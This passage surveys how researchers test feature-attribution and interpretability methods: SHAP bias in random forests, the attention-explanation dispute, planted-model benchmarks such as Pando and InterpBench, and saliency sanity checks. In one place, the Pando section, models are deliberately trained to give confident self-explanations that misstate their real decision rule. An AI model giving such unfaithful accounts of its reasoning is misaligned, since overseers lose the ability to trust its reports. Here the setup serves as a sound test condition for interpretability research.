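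Neither SHAP's model-agnostic versions nor surrogate trees use the model's internals. If a new method is meant to recover the model's internal steps but gets them wrong, its feature list can still match theirs, because a wrong account of the steps may well include the right inputs.

Interventional SHAP and TREPAN both run the model on unrealistic rows, so both can reflect how it behaves on those rows. Kumar and colleagues point out that this behaviour has little to do with what the model learned from its data. Researchers have also built models for which popular explainers agree on an innocuous but false explanation.

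SHAP and trees can also favour the same types of feature. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, simulated tables of 120 rows with one continuous feature and four others that had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the five was related to the outcome. He fitted forests of 400 trees to 100 such tables. The forests' built-in importance, which is based on the gain from each split, strongly favoured the features with many values. SHAP showed a milder form of the same bias. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature affected the outcome, shifting its probability between 35% and 65%, and both methods still inflated the importance of the other features.

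Loecher found a similar pattern in data on *Titanic* passengers. He included passenger ID as a feature for predicting survival, and for one passenger it had the second-largest SHAP value. When he shuffled the IDs, the spread of their SHAP values barely changed, which is strong evidence that the IDs carried no real information.

SHAP may still have described these forests accurately, as it may have described XGBoost in the experiments by Dunn and colleagues. But SHAP and a forest's own importance scores reflect the same bias here, so a match between them is not independent evidence that a feature matters in the world.

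As a remedy, Loecher compares SHAP values from two forests, one trained on the rows being explained and one trained on other rows. In one simulation with 240 rows, one forest's values explained 91% of the variance in the other's for the informative feature, and at most 5% for each other feature. He then shrinks each feature's SHAP values according to how well the two sets match. This comparison is useful because the forests overfit different rows, so they are unlikely to give an irrelevant feature the same SHAP values by chance.

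The people who run the check can also introduce shared error. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson (2018) in a company's data science team. Managers there decided that a model was useful because some highly weighted features in its feature importance list matched their business intuitions. If developers choose a SHAP setting whose ranking looks sensible and then revise a new method until its ranking looks sensible too, the two rankings will tend to match.

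Kumar and colleagues conclude that people should avoid Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. The warning applies equally to using SHAP to check another method, because a match with a SHAP ranking has no clear meaning if nobody can say what the ranking means for the given model.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers who study language models have argued at length about whether agreement can validate an explanation. Many of these models use attention, which gives each word a weight when combining information from a text. People often display the weights as a heatmap and treat the words with high weights as the reasons for the prediction.

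*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) traces the dispute to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that if attention is a faithful explanation, its ranking of the words should correlate with the rankings from established attribution methods. They tested this on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions. They compared its attention weights with gradient times input and with leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how the output changes. The correlations were weak, so they concluded that "attention is not explanation".

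Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Bastings and Filippova (2020) responded by asking why anyone should look for explanations in attention when other methods exist for that purpose. Some researchers accepted the test and tried to do better on it. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), for instance, modified a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated more closely with integrated gradients, and they presented this as an improvement.

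Neely and colleagues questioned the test itself, first in *Order in the Court*, a 2021 workshop paper, and then in a longer 2022 version. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. DeepLIFT measures changes from a reference input, and Deep-SHAP builds on it. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small version of the transformer BERT, on five tasks, including judging whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They trained each network three times and explained 500 test cases per run. The table gives the average Kendall's tau, excluding pairs of attribution methods that share an algorithm, such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP.

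| | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attribution methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, the established methods agreed with attention slightly more than they agreed with one another, so if a low correlation is a reason to reject attention, it is also a reason to reject them. The two versions of SHAP, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but on one set of film reviews they correlated at 0.81 for the BiLSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT. Whether a new method matched SHAP could therefore have depended on which version its developers ran.

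*Order in the Court* also uses a control, credited to Wiegreffe and Pinter, that replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights for every word. The BiLSTM's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all five tasks, while DistilBERT's fell by 1 to 18 points. Learned attention contributed almost nothing to the BiLSTM's accuracy, so the weak correlation between its attention weights and the attribution methods is little evidence about networks whose accuracy depends more on attention.

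Neely and colleagues give three arguments against using agreement as evaluation.

*Order in the Court* begins with the low correlations between established methods, which leave no obvious standard for a new method to meet. This is a persuasive criticism of Jain and Wallace's inference. By Bayes' rule, if a correct method would match a given established method only 15% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a mismatch lowers the probability that attention is correct from 0.50 to 0.49. However, the correlations would also be low if most of the methods were wrong about DistilBERT, so they do not show that all the methods are equally good. The paper considers the possibility that at most one method is close to the truth, but rejects it and concludes that agreement is a poor test. The correlations alone are not enough to choose between these two views.

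They also argue that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. In one film review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between rankings was 0.01 because the methods ordered the less important words differently. This is a stronger objection to rank correlation over all the words than to agreement in general. Comparing only the top few words might solve this, but Neely and colleagues reply that there is no systematic way to choose how many. Krishna and colleagues also found widespread disagreement between methods when they used top-k measures.

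The last argument is that there may be no single ideal ranking. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word is more important. A ranking also captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be faithful to it. This is the strongest of the arguments, but it applies only while importance is not precisely defined. Once researchers specify a value function and background data, each word has a definite SHAP value, and two programs that compute it ought to agree.

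The 2021 version proposes replacing agreement with diagnostic tests of explanation quality. The 2022 version instead suggests trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. Human judgement can show whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. According to both papers, rank correlation would be a fair measure if researchers had a correct ranking to compare with, and the 2022 paper describes a plan to construct toy data that would provide one.

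*Order in the Court* also supports a limited use of comparisons between methods. The low correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP shows that researchers cannot treat them as interchangeable, whichever is closer to the truth.

### Training a model so that its explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with an objective that gives weight λ to disagreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and weight 1 − λ to prediction error. As λ increased, agreement rose and accuracy fell, although the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets. The researchers say that more agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable. Its practical benefit, in their view, is that the choice of explanation method matters less to the people who use the results.

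They also checked whether training had made the explanations agree by making them uninformative. They added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often one appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on an electricity dataset, the rate fell from 11.8% with ordinary training to 9.1% with λ = 0.5. For SmoothGrad on a bank-marketing dataset, it fell from 43.1% to below 1%. This is good evidence that the explanations had not become arbitrary. It doesn't show that they rank the real features correctly, since a method can put every random column at the bottom and still rank the real features in the wrong order.

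The higher agreement has at least two possible causes. Training may have produced networks with simpler behaviour, which both methods describe more accurately. It may also have produced networks on which both methods give the same answer whether or not that answer is right. In the second case, wrong explanations match as often as correct ones, so by Bayes' rule a match is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

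Campbell and Fiske met a milder version of this problem in a study of trainee clinical psychologists. Staff and teammates rated the trainees on 22 traits, and the trainees rated themselves. The staff and teammate ratings agreed most closely. This may be partly because both groups were judging from the outside, but the staff had also been able to see the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Campbell and Fiske therefore gave more weight to the comparison between teammate ratings and self-ratings, which had lower correlations but more independent sources. A network trained for agreement may offer no such independent pair of methods, because the training also raised agreement between methods that were not part of the objective.

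## Tests on models whose workings are known

Researchers build or train planted models so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They can then check each explanation method against that explanation, without having to compare it with another method.

### Knowing the data and knowing the model

The easiest way to get an answer key is to simulate the data. Researchers choose a rule, generate outcomes from it and train a model on the resulting table. They then expect a good explanation to name the features in the rule. But a model can predict the outcomes perfectly without following the rule that generated them.

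Suppose Model A generates the outcomes, so that y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, and the table has a fourth column, x4, that always equals x2. Each of these three networks predicts every row correctly:

| The network computes | Global SHAP score of x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x1 + 2x4 + x3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3x1 + x2 + x4 + x3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are for interventional SHAP. An answer key taken from the rule gives x2 a score of 2 and x4 a score of 0, which is right only for the first network. If training produces the second network, a method loses marks for correctly reporting that the network uses x4 and gains marks for wrongly crediting x2.

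In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 datasets with two features each. In half of them, the outcome is the logical NOT of x1, so it does not depend on x2. They trained a decision tree and a random forest on each dataset, both limited to two levels of splits. In the four NOT datasets without noise, both models were 100% accurate, but their built-in importance scores for x2 were very different.

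| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Importance of x2 in the tree | Importance of x2 in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The forest gave x2 slightly more than half of the importance when the two features were perfectly correlated. An explanation that did the same would describe the forest correctly, but it would be wrong about the rule and about the tree, which never used x2.

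### Simulated tables

Ayad and colleagues tested six explanation methods on their datasets, including LIME and three versions of SHAP. The SHAP versions gave very similar explanations, which were also the furthest from the answer key. This appears to be a clear example of methods that agree with each other and are wrong.

The answer key for the NOT datasets is questionable, though. It gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score equal to its correlation with x1, because of x2's indirect influence, so the two features get equal credit when the correlation is 1. But the main comparisons evaluate explanations of the decision trees, and TreeSHAP gives no credit to a feature that a tree never tests. SHAP may therefore have scored lower on these datasets because it described the tree correctly.

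The other half of the datasets use XOR, where the outcome is positive if exactly one of two conditions holds. The key gives each feature 0.5 because both are necessary. But in the simulation, one feature has an average of 0 and the other an average of 1. If both conditions have their cut-off at 0, one holds in half of the rows and the other in 84%. Exact SHAP scores for the rule itself would then be 73% for the first feature and 27% for the second. SHAP scores could therefore be correct for a perfect model and still not match the key, as in the experiment by Dunn and colleagues.

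LIME gave too much credit to irrelevant features, such as x2 in the NOT datasets. This result is easier to interpret because neither the rule nor the tree uses x2 when x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. Ayad and colleagues advise against using LIME on data with irrelevant columns.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided the problem of stand-in features by leaving out correlations. Their outcomes are sums of separate effects plus noise:

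y = β₀ + β₁g(x1) + β₂g(x2) + … + βₚg(xₚ) + ε.

The coefficient β sets the strength of each effect, and the function g sets its shape. In this design, no other column can replace a missing feature, so a network that predicts well must compute nearly the same function as the rule that generated the data.

Koenen and Wright trained networks on tables with 12 features and repeated each configuration 200 times. For each feature, they computed the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test rows. Many of the errors came from settings that papers rarely discuss. Gradient times input, for example, implicitly compares each row with a row of zeros, and it did worse when the features were not centred on zero, especially for nonlinear effects. Methods that let the user choose a reference row recovered when it was set to the average row. With standardised features and a separate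 yes-or-no column for each category, most methods' attributions correlated strongly with the true effects, and methods based on Shapley values were generally the most accurate.

Plain gradients failed this test. The gradient of a linear effect is the same in every row, so it can't track an effect that varies from row to row. In another experiment, however, Koenen and Wright made 10 of 20 features irrelevant and tested how well each method could pick out the other 10. Plain gradients did this almost perfectly for linear effects.

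Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different reference values. Their scoring favours this conclusion because it uses correlation, which ignores scale. If a method multiplied all its attributions for one feature by ten, that feature might move to the top of every ranking, but the method's score would not change. The simulations also contain no interactions, so a method that missed the x1x2 term in Model B would not score any lower. Some of any error may also come from the network rather than the method. Attributions were less accurate for weak effects, which Koenen and Wright expected because networks also learn weak effects less well.

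### The AGOP-IxG benchmark

A 2026 benchmark for tabular data, from Katakam's *AGOP-IxG* (2026), does include interactions. Katakam argues that checking methods against each other is circular because it rewards agreement instead of recovery of the true signal. The paper also introduces a new method, AGOP-IxG, so Katakam is testing his own competitor to SHAP on a benchmark he designed. AGOP-IxG is a form of gradient times input that first filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varies most across the training data.

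Each of the three tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula scores each class, and the label is the class with the highest score after the simulation adds some noise. In the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, 15 of the features are pure noise, and in the interaction task 14 are. Katakam trained the same type of network on each task and scored the methods on test rows that the network classified correctly. The table shows Spearman's correlation with the answer key and the share of attribution that went to noise features, which should be zero. Both are averaged over four repetitions.

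| Method | Linear: correlation | Linear: noise share | Sparse: correlation | Sparse: noise share | Interaction: correlation | Interaction: noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
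| LIME | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The correlations look worse than they are. On the linear task, the 15 noise features all tie at zero in the answer key, while the methods give them small, unequal scores. With the usual treatment of ties, even a method that ordered the other five features perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.76. Spreading attribution evenly over all the features would give a noise share of 0.75 on the first two tasks and 0.70 on the third. LIME did only a little better than this on the nonlinear tasks.

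However, the answer key comes from the formula that generated the data. Katakam reports that the network reached 100% accuracy on the training rows, even though noise had changed some of their labels. To fit those labels, the network must have learned something other than the formula, and it may well have used noise features. Part of SHAP's 41% noise share on the sparse task could therefore accurately describe the network. Katakam excludes rows that the network gets wrong because it may have used noise features there, but the same network produces the correct predictions, so those may rely on noise features too.

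The nonlinear keys also suit some methods better than others. They multiply each feature's distance from its average by the gradient of the true formula, the kind of quantity AGOP-IxG estimates. One class score in the interaction task is x0x1 + x2. For a row with x0x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1, the key gives x0 and x1 a score of 1.5 each and x2 a score of 1. If the features are independent, SHAP splits the product equally between x0 and x1, giving scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which puts x2 first. SHAP would lose marks on this row even if the network had learned the formula exactly.

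On two real datasets, Katakam used a different test, which removes features and retrains the model. All five methods scored about the same, and AGOP-IxG came last on one of the datasets.

### Forcing a model to use a known feature

Testing an attribution method against a known answer requires some guarantee about what the model learned. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, get this guarantee by altering real data so that a model can be accurate only by using a feature they have chosen. Their motivating example is a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A model might learn to detect the stamp instead of the disease, and people rely on attribution methods to reveal this.

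The procedure first keeps each original label with probability r and flips it otherwise. When r is 0.5, nothing in the original images predicts the new labels. The procedure then alters part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every positive case. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r at 0.5 and 200 test images, the probability that such a model gets at least 95% of them right is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

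Earlier benchmarks lacked this guarantee. One from 2020 paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds, on the assumption that an accurate network must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images was accurate when given only the background and also when given only the animal. An attribution to the animal could therefore have been correct.

Researchers trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, using labels assigned by coin toss and five kinds of image alteration, such as blurring, a change of hue or a watermark. In 70% of the runs, test accuracy was above 95%. Because the labels were random, these networks must have relied on the alterations, so nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it placed only 69% of the attribution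 there on average, compared with about 40% for a random heatmap. The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent, although its absence is just as informative to a network that has learned to look for it.

In a version for text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A BiLSTM classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Because the labels were random, it could only do this by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. This is much stronger evidence against treating attention as a measure of importance than a low correlation with other methods, because here the important words are known.

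Some of the attribution outside the altered region may still be accurate. The network's high accuracy shows that the other pixels rarely change the predicted class, but they may still shift its confidence, which an attribution can reflect. The test can catch methods that overlook an important feature. However, a method that ignored the network and simply correlated inputs with labels would pass, because the altered feature is the only one that predicts the label.

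Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which developers train models that must use certain features and check that their chosen method finds them. This is easy to do with tabular data. A bank could replace each outcome in its loan data with a coin toss, overwrite a column such as the branch code with the same results, train a network on the altered data and check whether the new method ranks that column first.

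### Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) address this blind spot by testing what a method adds to the information in the model's inputs and outputs. They sample a decision tree at random and train a language model to follow it, so the tree is the correct answer rather than a comparison method. They then test whether explanation methods help to recover the tree.

Each model answers yes-or-no questions in one of three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request breaks a policy. Each input is a sentence giving the values of ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price. The sampled tree uses one to four of these fields. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of a tree's decisions, and kept only models that followed the tree on more than 95% of new inputs. They trained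 20 models for each combination of tree depth, setting and type of self-explanation, 720 in total.

Self-explanation matters because a language model can sometimes simply say what its rule is. If it does, an impressive result from an internal method may reflect information that was available by asking. The benchmark therefore has three conditions:

- In the faithful condition, training examples include a short reason that cites the true rule, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70".
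- In the absent condition, the examples contain only the decisions, and a model asked for a reason usually gives an empty or invented one.
- In the misleading condition, the examples include confident reasons from a different tree that shares no fields with the true one.

The paper also proves a limit on what an internal method can add. Let D be the labelled inputs, V the model's own explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the method's output. The best achievable accuracy with W exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

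√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about the answer beyond D, V and X. If a faithful self-explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no internal method can improve the predictions.

Every method uses the same ten randomly chosen inputs and the model's decisions on them. A stronger language model, GPT-5.1, reads these cases along with the output of one explanation method and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then uses the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The black-box comparison follows the same steps without any explanation, so it is allowed the same number of queries. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the model's decisions, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

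| Information in addition to the ten cases | Absent | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box comparison) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

RelP (relevance patching) is a variant of the gradient method that changes the rules for passing credit back through the layers. It beat the black-box comparison by 4.7 points in the absent condition, 6.4 in the faithful and 3.7 in the misleading. Plain gradients gained 2.6 to 2.9 points. The other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. These were sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many simpler features, the logit lens, which converts the activity of intermediate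 layers into words, and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another. In the faithful condition, simply asking the model worked best.

Gradients helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues score field-finding with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. In the absent condition, RelP scored 78.4% and the black-box comparison scored 61.6%. For trees that used four fields, the F1 gap was 22.7 points, although prediction accuracy differed by less than four points. An agent that knows the fields must still find the thresholds to have the whole rule.

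The gains in accuracy are less impressive when compared with the results of a simple program that used nothing from inside the model. The program sampled 200,000 trees, kept those that fitted the ten cases and took a vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, which put it only 0.2 points below RelP in the misleading condition and above plain gradients in two of the three. The program had an unfair advantage, because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a small tree. Still, its scores show that the ten cases contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so a method that beats GPT-5.1's black-box score has not necessarily found anything unavailable from outside the model. RelP's lead in finding fields is more convincing, because the voting program reached only 68.0% there.

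To see why most methods failed, the team examined their scores for five of the fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field was in the model's tree accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19.0% for plain gradients, but at most 2.3% for the other methods. With the logit lens, 46.8% of the variation depended on which field was being scored. It tended to give the same fields high scores whether or not the model used them, which a test on a single model could easily have missed. The activity wheel in Campbell and Fiske's example had the same problem, giving similar readings for hunger and thirst.

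Pando's answer key covers which fields and thresholds determine the output, so it can test claims about input-output behaviour but can't confirm a claim about the internal steps. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the language models compute their decisions as trees.

### Planted circuits

To test claims about a model's internal steps, researchers need a model whose internals are known. Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between words, and small conventional networks called MLPs. A circuit is a subset of these components that carries out a particular task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have written programs that search for circuits.

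A tool called Tracr can translate a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its circuit is known exactly. But most of these weights are zero, which makes the transformer very different from one trained in the ordinary way. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2.

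Model C, 2x1x2 + 0.5x3, can illustrate the training. Suppose one component should compute the product x1x2 and another should combine it with x3. For the input (+1, +1, +1), the output is 2.5. During training, we also run the network on (+1, −1, +1), copy the first component's activity and insert it into the original run. This changes the product from +1 to −1, so the output should fall to −1.5. Training penalises the network if it doesn't. Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty for components outside the planned circuit. Swapping the activity of one of these components must leave the output at 2.5. Without this penalty, the extra components could help compute the output, and the planned circuit would not fully describe how the network works. In the 16 models they used for their main evaluation, both requirements held in every validation case.

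They then tested five programs that search for circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly outperformed a version of subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The difference between the two was less clear in an earlier comparison based on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each change, performed poorly. A variant that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, was competitive with ACDC.

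Later work uses the same models to test how researchers score circuits. To compute the usual score, researchers remove everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of ten InterpBench circuits for others, producing many altered circuits of the same size. They compared the usual score with how often each circuit gave the same answers as the full model on new inputs.

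The two measures sometimes disagreed badly. In one task, when Geng and colleagues replaced the removed signals with zeros, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. When they took the replacement signals from other inputs, the share of comparisons in which the worse circuit scored higher fell to 1.1% for that task. Across the ten tasks, the worse of two altered circuits still scored higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of comparisons with this method. Their test of answers also removes signals from the network, so it is an imperfect measure of which circuit is better. But the planted circuits scored at least 97.3% on it, which suggests that it can identify a correct circuit.

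### Are planted models realistic?

Planted models may differ from the models people want to explain. *InterpBench*'s transformers perform small tasks with circuits designed by people or taken from short programs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark built mainly around other tasks and models, calls such tasks relatively simple for this reason. A method could succeed on planted models and fail on a large model that handles thousands of tasks.

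Gupta and colleagues compared both their transformers and Tracr's with ordinarily trained ones, and found that the weights of their own were distributed much more like those of the ordinary ones. For 11 tasks, they also removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured how accuracy changed. On every task, the changes in their models were closer to those in ordinary transformers than the changes in Tracr's models were. This is good evidence that the new models are better test subjects than Tracr's. However, the ordinary transformers were trained on the same small tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about large language models.

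Zhong and colleagues concede that Pando gives up some realism, but argue that its negative results are still informative because a method that fails in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only to failures. RelP's success with four fields or fewer doesn't show that it would work on a model whose decisions depend on hundreds of factors.

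The argument also depends on the planted setting being easier in every respect, which may not be true for sparse autoencoders. The study used autoencoders trained on the original Gemma, before fine-tuning added the tree, so they may have no feature for the new rule. Zhong and colleagues tested a related concern by mixing general text or instructions into the fine-tuning data to keep the model's internal representations closer to the original. The autoencoders still did about as well as the black-box comparison. This makes the negative result more credible, although autoencoders trained on the fine-tuned models would be a fairer test.

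The objection is weaker for Zhou and colleagues' approach, because they train ordinary networks normally and change only the data. But their models depend almost entirely on one feature, while real models often combine many weak ones. In tabular data, developers could plant several features of different strengths, including some that matter only in combination.

### Measuring how often wrong methods match SHAP

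By Bayes' rule, the value of a match with SHAP depends on how often wrong methods also match it. Planted models make it possible to measure this rate instead of guessing it. Researchers would run SHAP and a range of other methods on many planted models. They would mark each explanation as correct or wrong according to the answer key, and separately record whether it passed the usual check against SHAP. Invented results for 200 explanations might look like this:

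| | Matches SHAP | Does not match SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong explanations | 55 | 45 |

Here wrong explanations match 55% of the time, so a match would raise the probability that a new method is correct only from 0.50 to 0.59.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. Katakam's benchmark has attributions from SHAP and four other methods for the same rows, but it would need an answer key for the network instead of the formula. Pando has such a key but did not test SHAP. Ten fields give 1,024 possible sets of known fields, so computing SHAP by brute force with 100 background inputs would take about 100,000 runs of the model for each prediction. That is a lot of computation for 720 models, but sampling would reduce the number of runs.

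The measured rate would depend heavily on which wrong methods the researchers include. Random rankings of twenty features would almost never match SHAP, so a benchmark full of them would make the usual check look excellent. Methods that make realistic errors are more informative, such as one that reads correlations from the data or one that leaves out interactions.

The answer key must also cover everything the method claims. Suppose researchers build models of the form 3x1 + 2x2 + c·x1x2 + x3, with c anywhere between −6 and 6 except 0. The faulty method from the Model B example reports 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 for all of them. SHAP ranks the features in the order x1, x2, x3 for every such model, so the faulty method's ranking always matches. If the key contains only the ranking, the benchmark will count all of these explanations as correct. With the formula in the key, the benchmark will mark them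 all wrong and show that 100% of the wrong explanations match SHAP's ranking.

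## Tests that a wrong method should fail

Researchers can run a negative control on the model they already have, whereas a planted model has to be built with a known answer. They remove something the explanation should depend on, such as everything the model has learned, and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it did not come from what they removed. This is the simplest form of discriminant validity, in which one method should give different answers for two models.

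### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two controls for saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. A saliency map gives each pixel a score and shows the scores as a heatmap. The largest network they used was Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. The smaller ones classify handwritten digits or items of clothing.

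The first control removes what the network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards until every layer is random. Inception v3 took 17 stages.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

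In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact.

The second control removes the connection between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. In their example, diagnoses are randomly assigned to CT scans. An explanation that stays the same after this change did not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

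| Method | How it scores pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Passes |
| GradCAM | Activity in the last convolutional layer, weighted by its gradients | Passes |
| Guided BackProp | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Fails |
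| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Mixed |

Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For the two mixed methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and ranking the pixels by absolute score still gave a similar order. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

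Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image. An edge detector uses neither the network nor the labels, yet its output looked very similar to Guided BackProp's maps. It also highlighted the object in the photograph, so a viewer who knows that the network answered "bird" could easily mistake the bird's outline for the reason for that answer. The team traced the similarity to the network's architecture. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so the map shows edges even when the weights are random.

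### Objections to the saliency tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already objected to using absolute values. Their reply to an early version of the work, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, showed that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. The objection is fair, because positive and negative scores mean opposite things, but it doesn't help a viewer who looks only at the outline in the heatmap.

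A method can also fail because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit. The correct maps would then be similar, and a sound method would fail. Their revised test takes the task into account:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(t | x).

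Here S(x; M) is the saliency map of image x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability of task t given x. The original test in effect uses a single natural task for each image.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which the maps should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they placed two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the network trained on these pairs, but both objects for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

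The evidence is mostly example maps, but it refutes the claim that Guided BackProp is always independent of the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly treats a failure as specific to one combination of method, network and task. Someone debugging an ordinary image classifier still has good reason to avoid a method whose maps look the same for a trained classifier and a random one.

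Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to randomising layers from the top down because this leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give the grass a low score both before and after the top layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of a network with skip connections, which carry activity around a layer. The network's class scores remained correlated with the originals, so its explanations should have stayed partly the same too. These arguments account for similar maps early in the test, but not for Guided BackProp's result at the last stage, when no layer was intact.

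Their other objection concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. It contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between maps A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to the minimum. A method that returned random noise would pass with an excellent score. Gradients in networks of this kind resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

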